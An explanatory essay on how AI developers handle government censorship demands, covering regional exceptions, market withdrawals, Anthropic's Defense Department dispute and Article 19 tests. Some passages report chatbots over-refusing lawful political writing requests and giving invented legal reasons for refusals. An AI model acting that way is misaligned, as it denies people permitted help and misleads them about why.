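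Applying every country's bans to all users also becomes more restrictive as more countries add bans. If 20 states each banned five different topics, a single worldwide product would have to avoid all 100, whereas a product with country-specific exceptions would withhold only five from each user. If two states require opposite statements, a single version cannot comply with both.

Courts have not ruled out worldwide orders. In September 2019 the EU's highest court held that European law does not require Google to remove search results worldwide when someone invokes the right to be forgotten. Nine days later, the same court held in a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook that European law does not prevent a national court from ordering the worldwide removal of a post. Both cases concern existing pages and posts. An order to stop a model from generating a statement anywhere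 in the world would be harder to carry out and verify.

A single rule for all countries still has an advantage, because foreign journalists and users notice a restriction that affects everyone, and a company that gives in to one government has to answer to all its other customers. A restriction that applies in one country loses the company far less business and brings far less bad publicity, so the company may accept more such restrictions. Notices in each answer only partly reduce this danger, because most people who see them live under the law and may not be free to complain. OpenAI could inform everyone else by publishing a list of the exceptions, with the country, the law and the type of content removed for each. In its February policy, OpenAI promises to tell users when they receive an altered answer, but it does not promise such a list.

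## Leaving a market or refusing a contract

A developer that won't change its model's answers for a government, even in a separate national version, can withhold all or part of the product. Withdrawal can mean keeping the product out of a whole country, refusing to supply a particular customer, or having the model decline questions on certain subjects.

| Form | Example | Reason the company gave |
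|---|---|---|
| Never entering | Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China | Legal, regulatory and security risks |
| Leaving | Google closed its censored Chinese search engine in 2010 | A cyberattack and limits on free speech |
| Blocking access | OpenAI cut off programmers in China in July 2024 | It does not support the region |
| Refusing a contract term | Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use in February 2026 | Claude was not safe for those uses |
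| Switching off a topic | Google limited Gemini's answers about elections in 2024 | Caution about an important subject |
| Using a partner's model | Apple chose Alibaba's AI for iPhones sold in China | The need to meet Chinese regulations |

Only Google's exit from China was clearly a refusal to censor for a government. The other cases mostly concerned security, regulation or permitted uses, even when politicians described them in ideological terms.

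### Google's exit from China

Google opened a Chinese search engine, google.cn, in January 2006. It removed results that the government banned and told users when some were missing, much as OpenAI now promises to do in ChatGPT. In January 2010, Google disclosed that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to access the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It linked the attack to growing limits on free speech and announced that it would stop censoring results. The government would not allow an uncensored search engine, so in March Google began sending users to its site in Hong Kong.

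Even this case involved security as well as ideology, because Google had accepted censorship for four years and changed its policy only after the attack. The exit also gave people in mainland China little new information, because state filters blocked sensitive results from Hong Kong. Within about a year, Google's share of Chinese searches fell from roughly a third to roughly a fifth, and most of those users went to its Chinese rival Baidu, which censored its results.

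Google stopped censoring results itself, but it later began developing another censored search engine for China. Journalists revealed the project in 2018, and Google abandoned it after protests from employees and American politicians.

### Why American chatbots are missing from China

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given reasons for restricting access from China, and neither company's reasons mention the Chinese rules on political content.

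In June 2024, OpenAI warned programmers in China that it would soon block their use of its API. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg only that the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from places it does not support (*OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China*, 2024). Bloomberg could not establish why OpenAI made the decision, but noted that the US government was pressing to limit Chinese access to advanced AI. Yicai reported that the block began on 9 July and also covered Hong Kong and Macao. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* lists Cuba, Iran, Russia, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela among the other unsupported countries. No government had forced OpenAI to act, according to GZERO Media, which thought the company was probably anticipating trouble.

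China had long blocked ChatGPT when OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, so OpenAI did not give up an open consumer market. China's content rules may be one reason OpenAI has never sought approval there, but OpenAI said nothing about the 2024 block that supports this explanation.

Anthropic already barred customers in China, but some Chinese companies were using Claude through foreign subsidiaries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions. Anthropic feared that Chinese law could compel such customers to share data or help intelligence services, and that they could train competing models on Claude's answers.

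This policy is political in a broad sense, since Anthropic wants powerful AI to "advance democratic interests". But Anthropic objects to who controls the customer and what that customer might do with Claude, so it would still object if Beijing allowed Claude to discuss Taiwan and Tiananmen freely.

Outside China, companies have also held back products because of disputes over privacy and regulation rather than political opinions. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the privacy regulator questioned how it handled personal data. OpenAI restored access after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data. In 2024, Meta kept a new model that could process images out of the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation.

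No major developer is known to have refused an American federal sale because of the rules on ideological neutrality.

### Withholding one topic

Google's restrictions on Gemini relate more closely to political content. In December 2023, the company announced that it would limit the election questions its chatbot answered in 2024, out of "an abundance of caution". It applied the limits in India in March 2024, before the country's general election, and extended them to other countries. When users asked about parties or candidates, Gemini referred them to Google Search.

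Google announced its policy about two months before the Indian government complained about Gemini's answer on Narendra Modi, so the complaint cannot explain the original decision. The limits looked like a concession because they followed the complaint by only a few weeks, and the complaint may have made Google more careful in India.

A developer loses much less by switching off a topic than by leaving a country, and the restriction treats every party alike. But it also withholds undisputed facts, such as which party a candidate belongs to. A government that wants less criticism before an election may be satisfied with a chatbot that doesn't answer questions about politicians. The developer would then be giving the government much of what it wants, even without training the model to favour anyone.

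### Letting a local partner answer

Apple sells iPhones in China with another company's AI. In most countries, iPhone users can send questions to ChatGPT through Siri, Apple's voice assistant. ChatGPT is not available in mainland China, and any chatbot offered to the public there needs approval. In August 2024, Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, said the company had to understand the Chinese requirements before committing to a date for its AI features. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold there.

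A foreign company with a Chinese partner does not have to train its own model to pass the Chinese tests or add an exception to its specification. Alibaba, Apple's partner, has the staff, the training data and the relationship with regulators. If an iPhone owner in Shanghai asks about Tiananmen, Alibaba will have decided how the model responds.

For that owner, the result may be the same as if Apple had censored the answer itself. The partner's model could also give the approved version in the middle of a long reply on an Apple-branded phone. Apple could reduce the confusion by labelling each answer with the name of the model's supplier.

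Working through a local partner does not remove the conflict for the company. American officials reportedly examined Apple's deal with Alibaba in 2025 because they feared it would help Alibaba improve its AI. A developer that used a Chinese partner could face the same scrutiny from American officials, even if it had not changed its own model's weights.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

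The largest recent dispute over a refused contract was about what the military could do with Claude, although President Trump described it in ideological language. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused the contract terms, he called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding to. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

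That autumn, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that the law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February and gave it three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He also warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

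Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He wanted to keep selling to the military on the existing terms. On 27 February, Trump issued his order, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws.

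#### Was the dispute about political content?

The dispute was about permitted uses of Claude. According to the court's account of the negotiations, the department never asked for Claude to give different answers about race, elections or any other political subject. Judges on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, likewise said that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation, in an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

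Officials described Anthropic in ideological terms. Hegseth accused it of putting "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". That language helped Anthropic in court because it suggested that the government was punishing the company for an opinion.

Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". They cited a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that anyone at the agency thought the refusals were malicious.

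#### Two courts, two results

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She wrote that the department could choose another vendor but could not impose these broader penalties. She relied partly on timing, because Anthropic's two limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling the company a risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, a senior defence official had written in an email to Amodei about the contract, "we are very close here".

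The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, while the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It also concluded that the refused contract term, not Anthropic's public statements, had prompted the exclusion.

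On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the California ruling blocks the government-wide ban. TechSpot reported in August that other federal agencies were still using Anthropic's products.

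The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is a greater threat to developers that train their models to refuse certain requests than the original dispute is. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority treated Claude's past refusals as evidence of risk. The department feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. An official could make the same argument against a model that declines to write propaganda for an occupied town. No court has decided such a case, and judges might defer less to the government outside military work.

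The government's supporters have a reasonable practical argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a critical system. A commander may not have time to ask lawyers whether a planned use counts as mass surveillance. A defence official claimed that Anthropic had suggested the department could phone it for permission to make exceptions.

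The argument is a weaker reason to call Anthropic a saboteur. The limits existed only in the contract, and the company could neither see the military's prompts nor switch off a model it had delivered. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin pointed out in an earlier ruling that the department could have avoided the uncertainty by letting the contract end. If its real concerns were about security, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

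### What users do after a withdrawal

When a company leaves a market, it no longer has to produce the answers that market's government wants, and its published specification can remain accurate everywhere it still operates. Its former users there have to look elsewhere for answers, and many find another source.

In China, some users reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise their location, or through other companies' apps. Before the 2024 block, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that programmers had sent their requests through foreign servers. Microsoft said at the time that customers in China could still reach OpenAI's models through its cloud service outside the country. By 2025, more Chinese companies were setting up subsidiaries in Singapore to get American technology, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. These accounts don't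 show how many people use such workarounds.

Italy's month without ChatGPT provides better evidence about usage. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for getting around blocks more often. A permanent block in China probably has a larger effect, because Italy's lasted only four weeks and VPNs are legal and easy to buy there, while the Chinese state blocks many of these tools.

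Domestic rivals gain from a withdrawal as well. Alibaba and Zhipu, a Chinese AI start-up, invited OpenAI's customers to switch as soon as news of the 2024 block spread. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) credits the absence of American products with spurring the growth of Chinese models. Other causes, including state support, make it hard to measure how much the absence contributed. But a student who switches from ChatGPT to a Chinese chatbot is then using a product that must follow the state's rules on political answers.

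Leaving a market is less complete when a developer releases its models' weights. OpenAI does not serve China, but people there can obtain copies of its gpt-oss models and run them without an account. A technically skilled user could ask one about Tiananmen and get an uncensored answer.

When a developer refuses a contract, the buyer can also go elsewhere. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that xAI accepted the department's terms too. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a safety layer, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was describing a competitor, so his remark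 is poor evidence of how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's refusal formally kept Claude out of the two uses, but it could not stop the military from using AI for them.

### When a threat to leave is credible

A company may be able to change a government's demand by threatening to leave, if both sides believe that it would. Let *C* be what compliance would cost the company, including customers and staff who object, and let *R* be the profit it would lose by leaving. Let *P* be any further penalty the state could impose on a company that refuses. The company does better by leaving only if

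C > R + P.

The government also has to care enough to give way. Let *L* be what it would lose without the product, after allowing for the best substitute, and let *D* be the value it places on its demand. It does better by giving way only if

L > D.

A sincere threat can therefore still fail. Google's 2010 threat to leave China was sincere, since the country provided only a small part of its revenue. But the Chinese government had Baidu, so *L* was small, and it cared a great deal about censorship, so *D* was large.

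OpenAI made a much less believable threat in May 2023, when Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave. The EU is one of the richest markets in the world, so few people could have expected OpenAI to abandon it over rules still under negotiation.

The penalty for refusing threatened Anthropic's revenue more than the loss of the contract did. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts, and investors were also worried.

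Anthropic refused anyway, which suggests that it thought compliance would do it more harm, or that it expected the courts to limit the penalty. Its refusal was easier to believe because it had accepted a loss before. An executive told the Financial Times that the 2025 ownership rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today.

The government had alternatives to Claude but could not switch immediately. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. But his department demanded up to six months of continued service, and it kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran because the software was deeply embedded in military systems. Replacing Claude would be hard at first and probably much easier later. A developer's threat to leave is therefore strongest just after a state has come to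 depend on its product, and it weakens as the state trains staff on a rival's.

A government may also punish a company for refusing in order to discourage others from doing the same. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI had already made its own deal with the department. If the main suppliers had all refused the same term, the department would have had no good substitute.

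Investors can push a developer to accept a government's terms or to refuse them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and new shareholders may dislike losing a large customer over a principle, or making a political concession that drives away customers elsewhere. A state that owns part of a developer, as Abu Dhabi does through its stake in OpenAI, can also threaten to withhold future investment, so leaving can cost the developer more than its revenue from the local market.

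A company's threat to leave over a demand about political answers should work best in a small country with no strong chatbot of its own. The company would lose little by leaving, and the government would have to explain to students and businesses why the product had gone. Open-weight models weaken the threat, because even a small state can now download one and adapt it. The result may be less capable than ChatGPT, but a government that cares mainly about political answers might accept that.

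## Whether a developer should comply

A developer may know what it would lose by obeying a government or by leaving the country, and still not know which it ought to do. Suppose a dam collapses in a country whose law forbids criticism of the president. The national auditor finds that the builder, a firm owned by the president's brother, used weak concrete. A woman who lives in a town below another of the firm's dams asks a chatbot why the first one failed.

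The argument for obeying the law has three premises:

1. States have authority over the services that companies offer on their territory.
2. A private company has no mandate to overrule them.
3. A restricted assistant serves people better than none.

Elon Musk combined the first two in April 2022, while he was trying to buy Twitter. He wrote that by "free speech" he meant "that which matches the law", and that people who wanted less of it could ask their government to pass laws restricting it. This is persuasive where people can vote a government out. But in the country with the dam, campaigning to change the law might itself be illegal.

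### How far a state's authority reaches

Hardly anyone disputes that a state may regulate a chatbot within its borders, but this authority doesn't extend beyond them. Inside the country, the state can punish fraud or protect children's data, and a company that earns revenue there can't choose which laws to obey.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (March 2026) tested whether speech restrictions reach beyond the countries that impose them. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta set up. Using an internet address in Australia, researchers asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five places that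 don't. Someone in Brisbane may lawfully hand out a flyer against the Saudi government, but would have got less help writing it than writing one against the British government.

Nicolas Suzor, who sits on the Board and helped lead the research, calls this "censorship-by-proxy" in *An Export We Don't Want*. The phrase suggests a government is behind the refusals, but the test could not establish that, and Suzor himself thinks poor checking by the companies could explain many of them. A model might also have learned from its training text that people go to prison for insulting the Thai king, and refuse in order to protect the user. The refusals are avoidable, since Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and poem. Whatever caused them, the first premise cannot justify them, because Saudi Arabia has no authority over what an Australian prints.

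### Two bans under Article 19

Even within its borders, a state can pass a law that a company has good reason not to help enforce. The usual international standard for judging such laws is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 states have joined. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers", and lets states restrict that freedom only under certain conditions. The committee of experts that monitors the treaty explained them in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011):

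- **Legality.** A public law must define the forbidden speech precisely enough for people to know what to avoid, and must not give officials unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. No other purpose counts.
- **Necessity.** The state must show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and a threat, and use the least intrusive measure that would work.

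Germany bans Holocaust denial, and many autocrats ban criticism of themselves. The tests give different results for these two bans, even though Germany and the autocrats can all say they are enforcing national law against harmful speech.

| Test | Germany's ban on Holocaust denial | A ban on criticising the president |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Probably passes, because it covers public denial of Nazi genocide in a manner likely to disturb the peace | Often fails, because an official can call almost any complaint criticism |
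| Legitimate aim | Passes, as protection for Jews against hatred | Weak, because heads of state must accept criticism and political opposition |
| Necessity | Disputed | Fails, because the Committee holds that punishing the media solely for criticising a government is never necessary |

The German ban must still satisfy Article 19, even though an elected parliament enacted it. In 1996, the Committee found that France had not violated Article 19 by convicting Robert Faurisson, an academic who denied that the Nazis had murdered Jews in gas chambers, reasoning that his statements could strengthen antisemitic feeling. But in 2011 it wrote that the Covenant does not permit general bans on mistaken opinions about past events. These positions are consistent only if a state punishes denial for stirring up hatred, rather than merely for getting history wrong. Germany's condition about disturbing the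 peace brings its law closer to the permitted kind.

The bans differ most clearly in whom they protect. Germany's law protects a minority from other people's hatred, while the president's law protects the president, who enforces it. Germans can also argue publicly that their law is a mistake and vote for a party that would repeal it.

An accurate answer about the dam would break the president's law, but a chatbot that answers accurately will almost never break the German law by denying the Holocaust. Obeying the German law therefore withholds very little knowledge from users. That law also makes exceptions for teaching and research, which should let a chatbot explain a denier's claims to a student in order to refute them.

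Developers should judge the particular law as well as the type of government, because elected governments also restrict criticism. The Oversight Board cites a UNESCO count of 160 countries where defamation is still a crime, although many rarely enforce such laws. In Turkey, for example, a court blocked Grok's insults about the elected president.

An official in an autocracy can object that his country never accepted this standard. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have not joined the Covenant, and China signed it in 1998 but never ratified it. This is a good objection to a claim that those states are breaking the treaty, but a weaker one to a company that uses Article 19 to decide its own conduct, provided the company applies the same tests to the German and US governments. The alternative is for executives to rely on their own opinions about free speech, and the official would have stronger grounds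 to object to that.

### What a company owes when law and rights conflict

The second premise, that companies have no mandate to overrule states, is strongest against a company that acts on those opinions. Nobody elected the executives of OpenAI or Anthropic, and Germans could fairly resent an American firm that ignored a German law because the law would be unconstitutional in the United States.

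But a company that declines to write the president's preferred answer does not overrule him, because his law stays in force and he can still ban the chatbot or find another supplier. The premise is a good reason not to break the law secretly, but it does not show that a company must supply whatever the law demands.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, also call for more than legal compliance. Under Principle 23, which Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23* gives with its official commentary, companies should comply with all applicable laws and, when those laws conflict with human rights, "seek ways to honour" the rights. Where a country's circumstances make full respect for rights impossible, companies should still respect them as far as they can and be able to show their efforts.

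Reuters Events objects that a company often cannot both obey the law and respect people's rights. This is correct. In the dam example, the law forbids an answer that the woman has a right to receive. The Principles do not specify which duty the company should break, and they are more useful before it has to choose. BIICL, the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, lists options such as complying in a different way, using the company's influence, acting with others, and challenging the law in court.

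The developer could comply and still do a lot of good by asking officials for the order and its legal basis in writing, then interpreting "criticism of the president" narrowly. The chatbot might report that the auditor blamed weak concrete and name the firm, without mentioning who owns it. The woman could then find out who built the dam above her town. If officials wanted a wider reading, they would at least have to say so explicitly.

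Technology companies also have their own standard, set by the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which companies, investors, academics and civil society groups formed in 2008. Its members have included Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Under *The GNI Principles*, members try to avoid or minimise the effect of government restrictions on their users. They must use their best efforts to make business partners do the same, so a developer that followed the rules would still have responsibilities if it passed sensitive questions to a local partner. Members must also deal with demands that governments make through third parties, presumably including state investors.

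GNI's supervision is less impressive than its rules. Independent assessors examine each member's conduct, but their assessments are confidential, and GNI publishes only a general report on each round. The rules also predate chatbots. They cover government demands to suppress expression, "remove content" or limit access to information, but do not mention demands that a company make a statement.

### A restricted assistant or none

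Google's lawyer Andrew McLaughlin defended the third premise in January 2006, when the company opened its censored search engine in China. He conceded that filtering results compromised Google's mission, but argued that offering no search to a fifth of the world's population would compromise it far more. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, which most people use for homework, work or health. A farmer who needs advice about a sick goat gains nothing when a developer leaves the country rather than protect the president's reputation.

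OpenAI has used a more strategic version of this argument to justify its data-centre project in the UAE. According to Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence*, the company wants to spread AI that upholds democracy and free expression before China can spread an autocratic kind. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations expects greater American involvement to reduce the use of Chinese technology in the UAE. He may well be right, but an American chatbot can follow the same speech laws as a Chinese one. The head of a political advisory firm, who did not want to be named, expected this to happen. Jan Völkel, who monitors political change in the region, saw no particular reason to hope for improvement.

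The premise also depends on a restricted answer leaving people at least as well informed as no answer. That is true in the goat example but may not be in the dam example. Without a chatbot, the woman might have asked an engineer or a cousin who worked on the site, but she may not ask anyone else if a chatbot she trusts gives her a fluent explanation about heavy rain.

A defender can reply that the chatbot should refuse that one question and keep helping with everything else. This is a good reply where the state tolerates refusals, but China's tests limit them, and a government that wants praise will not be satisfied with a refusal. The third premise therefore supports staying in a country with a chatbot that sometimes declines to answer, but not with one that misleads people about matters they have to act on.

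The Global Network Initiative (GNI) does not tell its members whether to stay in difficult countries or leave. *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* notes that some members believe they can do more for human rights by staying. It also concedes that a government's policies may not improve even if companies act on principle and coordinate their lobbying. A company that stays in the hope of changing the president's mind should therefore have a justification for staying that holds even if he never changes it.

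### Removing speech and composing it

A search engine that deletes a link to the auditor's report withholds something another person wrote, whereas a chatbot writes its own answer. A company is more responsible for what it states than for what it declines to pass on, so a developer that follows a political mandate may end up speaking for the state.

US Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch drew a similar line in February 2023, during a hearing about YouTube's legal liability. He suggested that an AI system that generates poetry or polemics does more than select and arrange other people's content. He was discussing an American law that protects websites, but his reason for treating the two differently also applies to foreign censorship.

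Depending on what it writes, a chatbot's silent omission can amount to a false statement. Suppose it tells the woman, "After weeks of heavy rain, the reservoir overflowed and the dam gave way." Every part of the sentence could be true, but she asked for the cause, and she will conclude that it was the rain. Omitting the main cause makes the explanation wrong, whereas a list with one link missing is only shorter.

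If the chatbot adds that the law prevents it from reporting some of the official findings, the company has still obeyed the president. But it no longer presents the rain as the full explanation, so the woman knows that her question has another answer.

The worst case is affirmation, in which the chatbot tells her that the president's government built the dam to the highest standards and nobody could have prevented the disaster. The company is then using its own product to assert the state's false claim as fact. Albergotti reported that one participant in the UAE project hoped for a chatbot that projects the monarchy's political line. If OpenAI built one, that would involve affirmation. A developer could avoid the problem by having the chatbot attribute such claims to the government, unless officials insisted that it endorse them.

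International law treats forced affirmation as a separate wrong. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that freedom of expression includes the freedom not to express an opinion. Because that right belongs to people, a company cannot simply claim it for a chatbot. The better objection to affirmation is that the woman below the second dam would be relying on a sentence that its publisher had reason to know was false.

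A newspaper that obeys a court order to leave out a name does not become a mouthpiece for the court, even though its journalists compose every sentence it prints. So the fact that a chatbot composes its answers isn't enough to make a developer's compliance wrong. But an editor who removes a name will normally check that the remaining article is still accurate, and a developer can hold its chatbot to the same standard. Under that standard, the chatbot could say that auditors blamed weak concrete without mentioning the president's family, but it couldn't say that the concrete was sound.

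### Does one concession lead to another?

A developer might find a small, marked omission tolerable and still refuse it for fear of further demands. Once it has built a way to alter answers in one country, it can no longer claim that doing so is technically impossible, and other governments can ask for the same treatment. Each year that it earns money in the country, it also becomes more reluctant to lose that revenue.

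But companies routinely obey court orders without agreeing to everything a government wants. The precedent argument is a prediction about behaviour, so it needs evidence. The best evidence would come from comparing companies that gave way with similar companies that refused in the same country, looking at the number and breadth of the demands each later received and how many each accepted. A rise in demands on one company would prove little, because its audience may have grown or the government may have become stricter with everyone.

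Nobody has such a comparison for chatbots, but internet platforms provide some relevant cases. In April 2020, Reuters reported that Facebook had agreed to restrict many more "anti-state" posts in Vietnam after state telecom companies took its local servers offline. That November, a Facebook official told Reuters that the government had made further demands and was threatening to shut the service down. LinkedIn opened a censored Chinese version of its network in 2014. By 2021 it was hiding the profiles of some foreign journalists and academics from users in China, and that October it announced that it would close the network there, citing "greater compliance requirements".

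In both countries, demands grew after a company complied, as the argument predicts. But China was tightening its rules for everyone in those years, so LinkedIn might have faced the same pressure whatever it did in 2014. The Vietnamese case is better evidence because the new demands came within months and concerned the same kind of posts.

Wikipedia's dispute with Turkey shows what can happen after a refusal. Turkey blocked the site in April 2017 because its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, would not remove passages linking the Turkish state to militant groups in Syria. In December 2019, Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled that the block violated freedom of expression, and access returned the next month. The foundation had made no concession, but people in Turkey had gone more than two and a half years without Wikipedia. The foundation also had no advertising revenue to lose there, and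 the court was willing to rule against the government.

These few cases suggest that escalation is a real danger, but they don't show how often one concession causes the next. The Oversight Board's test doesn't address this question because it concerns restrictions that appear abroad, not successive demands. Regular reports on government requests would provide better data. Meta, Google and X already publish some information about demands to remove posts or search results, and the Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose requests that affect a model's answers at any stage, including training.

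A developer can also reduce the danger by giving reasons for each concession. If it obeys the German law because that law is precise, protects a vulnerable group and does not restrict accurate answers, the president cannot use the German case as a precedent, since his law meets none of those conditions. A developer that obeys only because Germany is a large market gives the government of any other large market grounds to ask for the same.

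### When a notice is not enough

People who defend changes that are marked for users usually assume that censorship is wrong mainly because it deceives. They reason that a notice treats users fairly because it ends the deception and lets them look elsewhere. OpenAI's promise to mark omissions made for legal reasons in ChatGPT reflects part of this reasoning, although the company has not claimed that a notice makes every restriction acceptable.

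The reasoning works for a user with other sources. A man in the capital who can read foreign newspapers sees the notice and finds the auditor's report within a minute. The woman below the second dam may be unable to do this, because the government has blocked the report and frightened the local press. Because of the notice, she knows that something is missing and avoids a false belief, but she is in the same danger because she doesn't know that the omission concerns the concrete in the dam above her house.

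A defender can answer that she is still better off than with a silent omission, since she might call a relative abroad, and that the government, not the developer, created the shortage of information. Both points are true, but they show only that a marked omission is better than a silent one, not that it is acceptable. What the developer may leave out should depend on what users need the information for. A notice might be enough when the chatbot withholds a joke about the president, but the concrete is a matter of safety, and a developer that can't report it in any form has a strong reason to refuse the order.

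The Oversight Board wants the notice to identify the country and the restriction, and to cover informal government pressure as well as formal requests. OpenAI's promise about omissions is narrower, covering only those "due to legal requirements". Without the broader rule, an answer changed at a ministry's informal request would give users no sign of the change.

Developers also can't leave the explanation to the model. In the Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but wrote one against Donald Trump all five times. In a reply to a user in Australia, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy, as the reason it could not generate the content. The Board warns that the reasons a model gives for refusing are not reliable. An invented legal excuse could mislead people as badly as a silent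 omission, so the notice should come from the company's record of what it changed and why.

### Do developers impose an ideology of their own?

A government that wants different answers can argue that it is replacing one ideology with another, because developers write values into their specifications and no specification can be completely neutral. If someone has to decide what a chatbot tells citizens about politics, an elected government may seem to have a better claim than a few executives in California.

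In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission took up the first half of this charge when it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that train models to "surreptitiously" produce ideologically motivated distortions. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls the premise speculative and contrasts it with the problem the Oversight Board had documented.

Better evidence supports a milder charge, that developers have restricted speech through caution and vague rules. The Future of Free Speech examined six leading systems in February 2024 and found that broad company rules often caused undue restrictions, according to its 2025 report *That Violates My Policies*. When the organisation looked again in April 2025, it found that some models had become more open.

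The usual reply is that users can choose another developer, and they do have real alternatives. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Opus 4 refused almost half of the requests for flyers and poems about Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. A user who found Claude too cautious could have quickly switched to Grok.

But choice helps only people who are able to choose. Civil servants and pupils often have to use whatever their institution has bought, and most users never compare enough answers to notice a slant. Switching from one American chatbot to another may not help with questions about China either, because Fortune (2026) reports a study in *Nature* that found evidence of Chinese state media in AI training data.

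In June 2026, Irene Khan, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, criticised both governments and companies. She warned that this freedom had been "privatised, monetised, manipulated, and unlawfully restricted", according to Dawn's *Freedom of expression 'shrinking dangerously'* (2026). CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* summarises her remedies, which include independent regulation and more openness from companies, within rules based on human rights law. A state could adopt all of these without dictating any of an AI model's answers about its president.

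The comparison between companies and governments also fails when a state can bind every developer at once. The woman could ask ChatGPT or Gemini if Anthropic's specification made Claude evasive about the dam, but if the president's law applied to every licensed chatbot, she would read about the rain whichever one she used.
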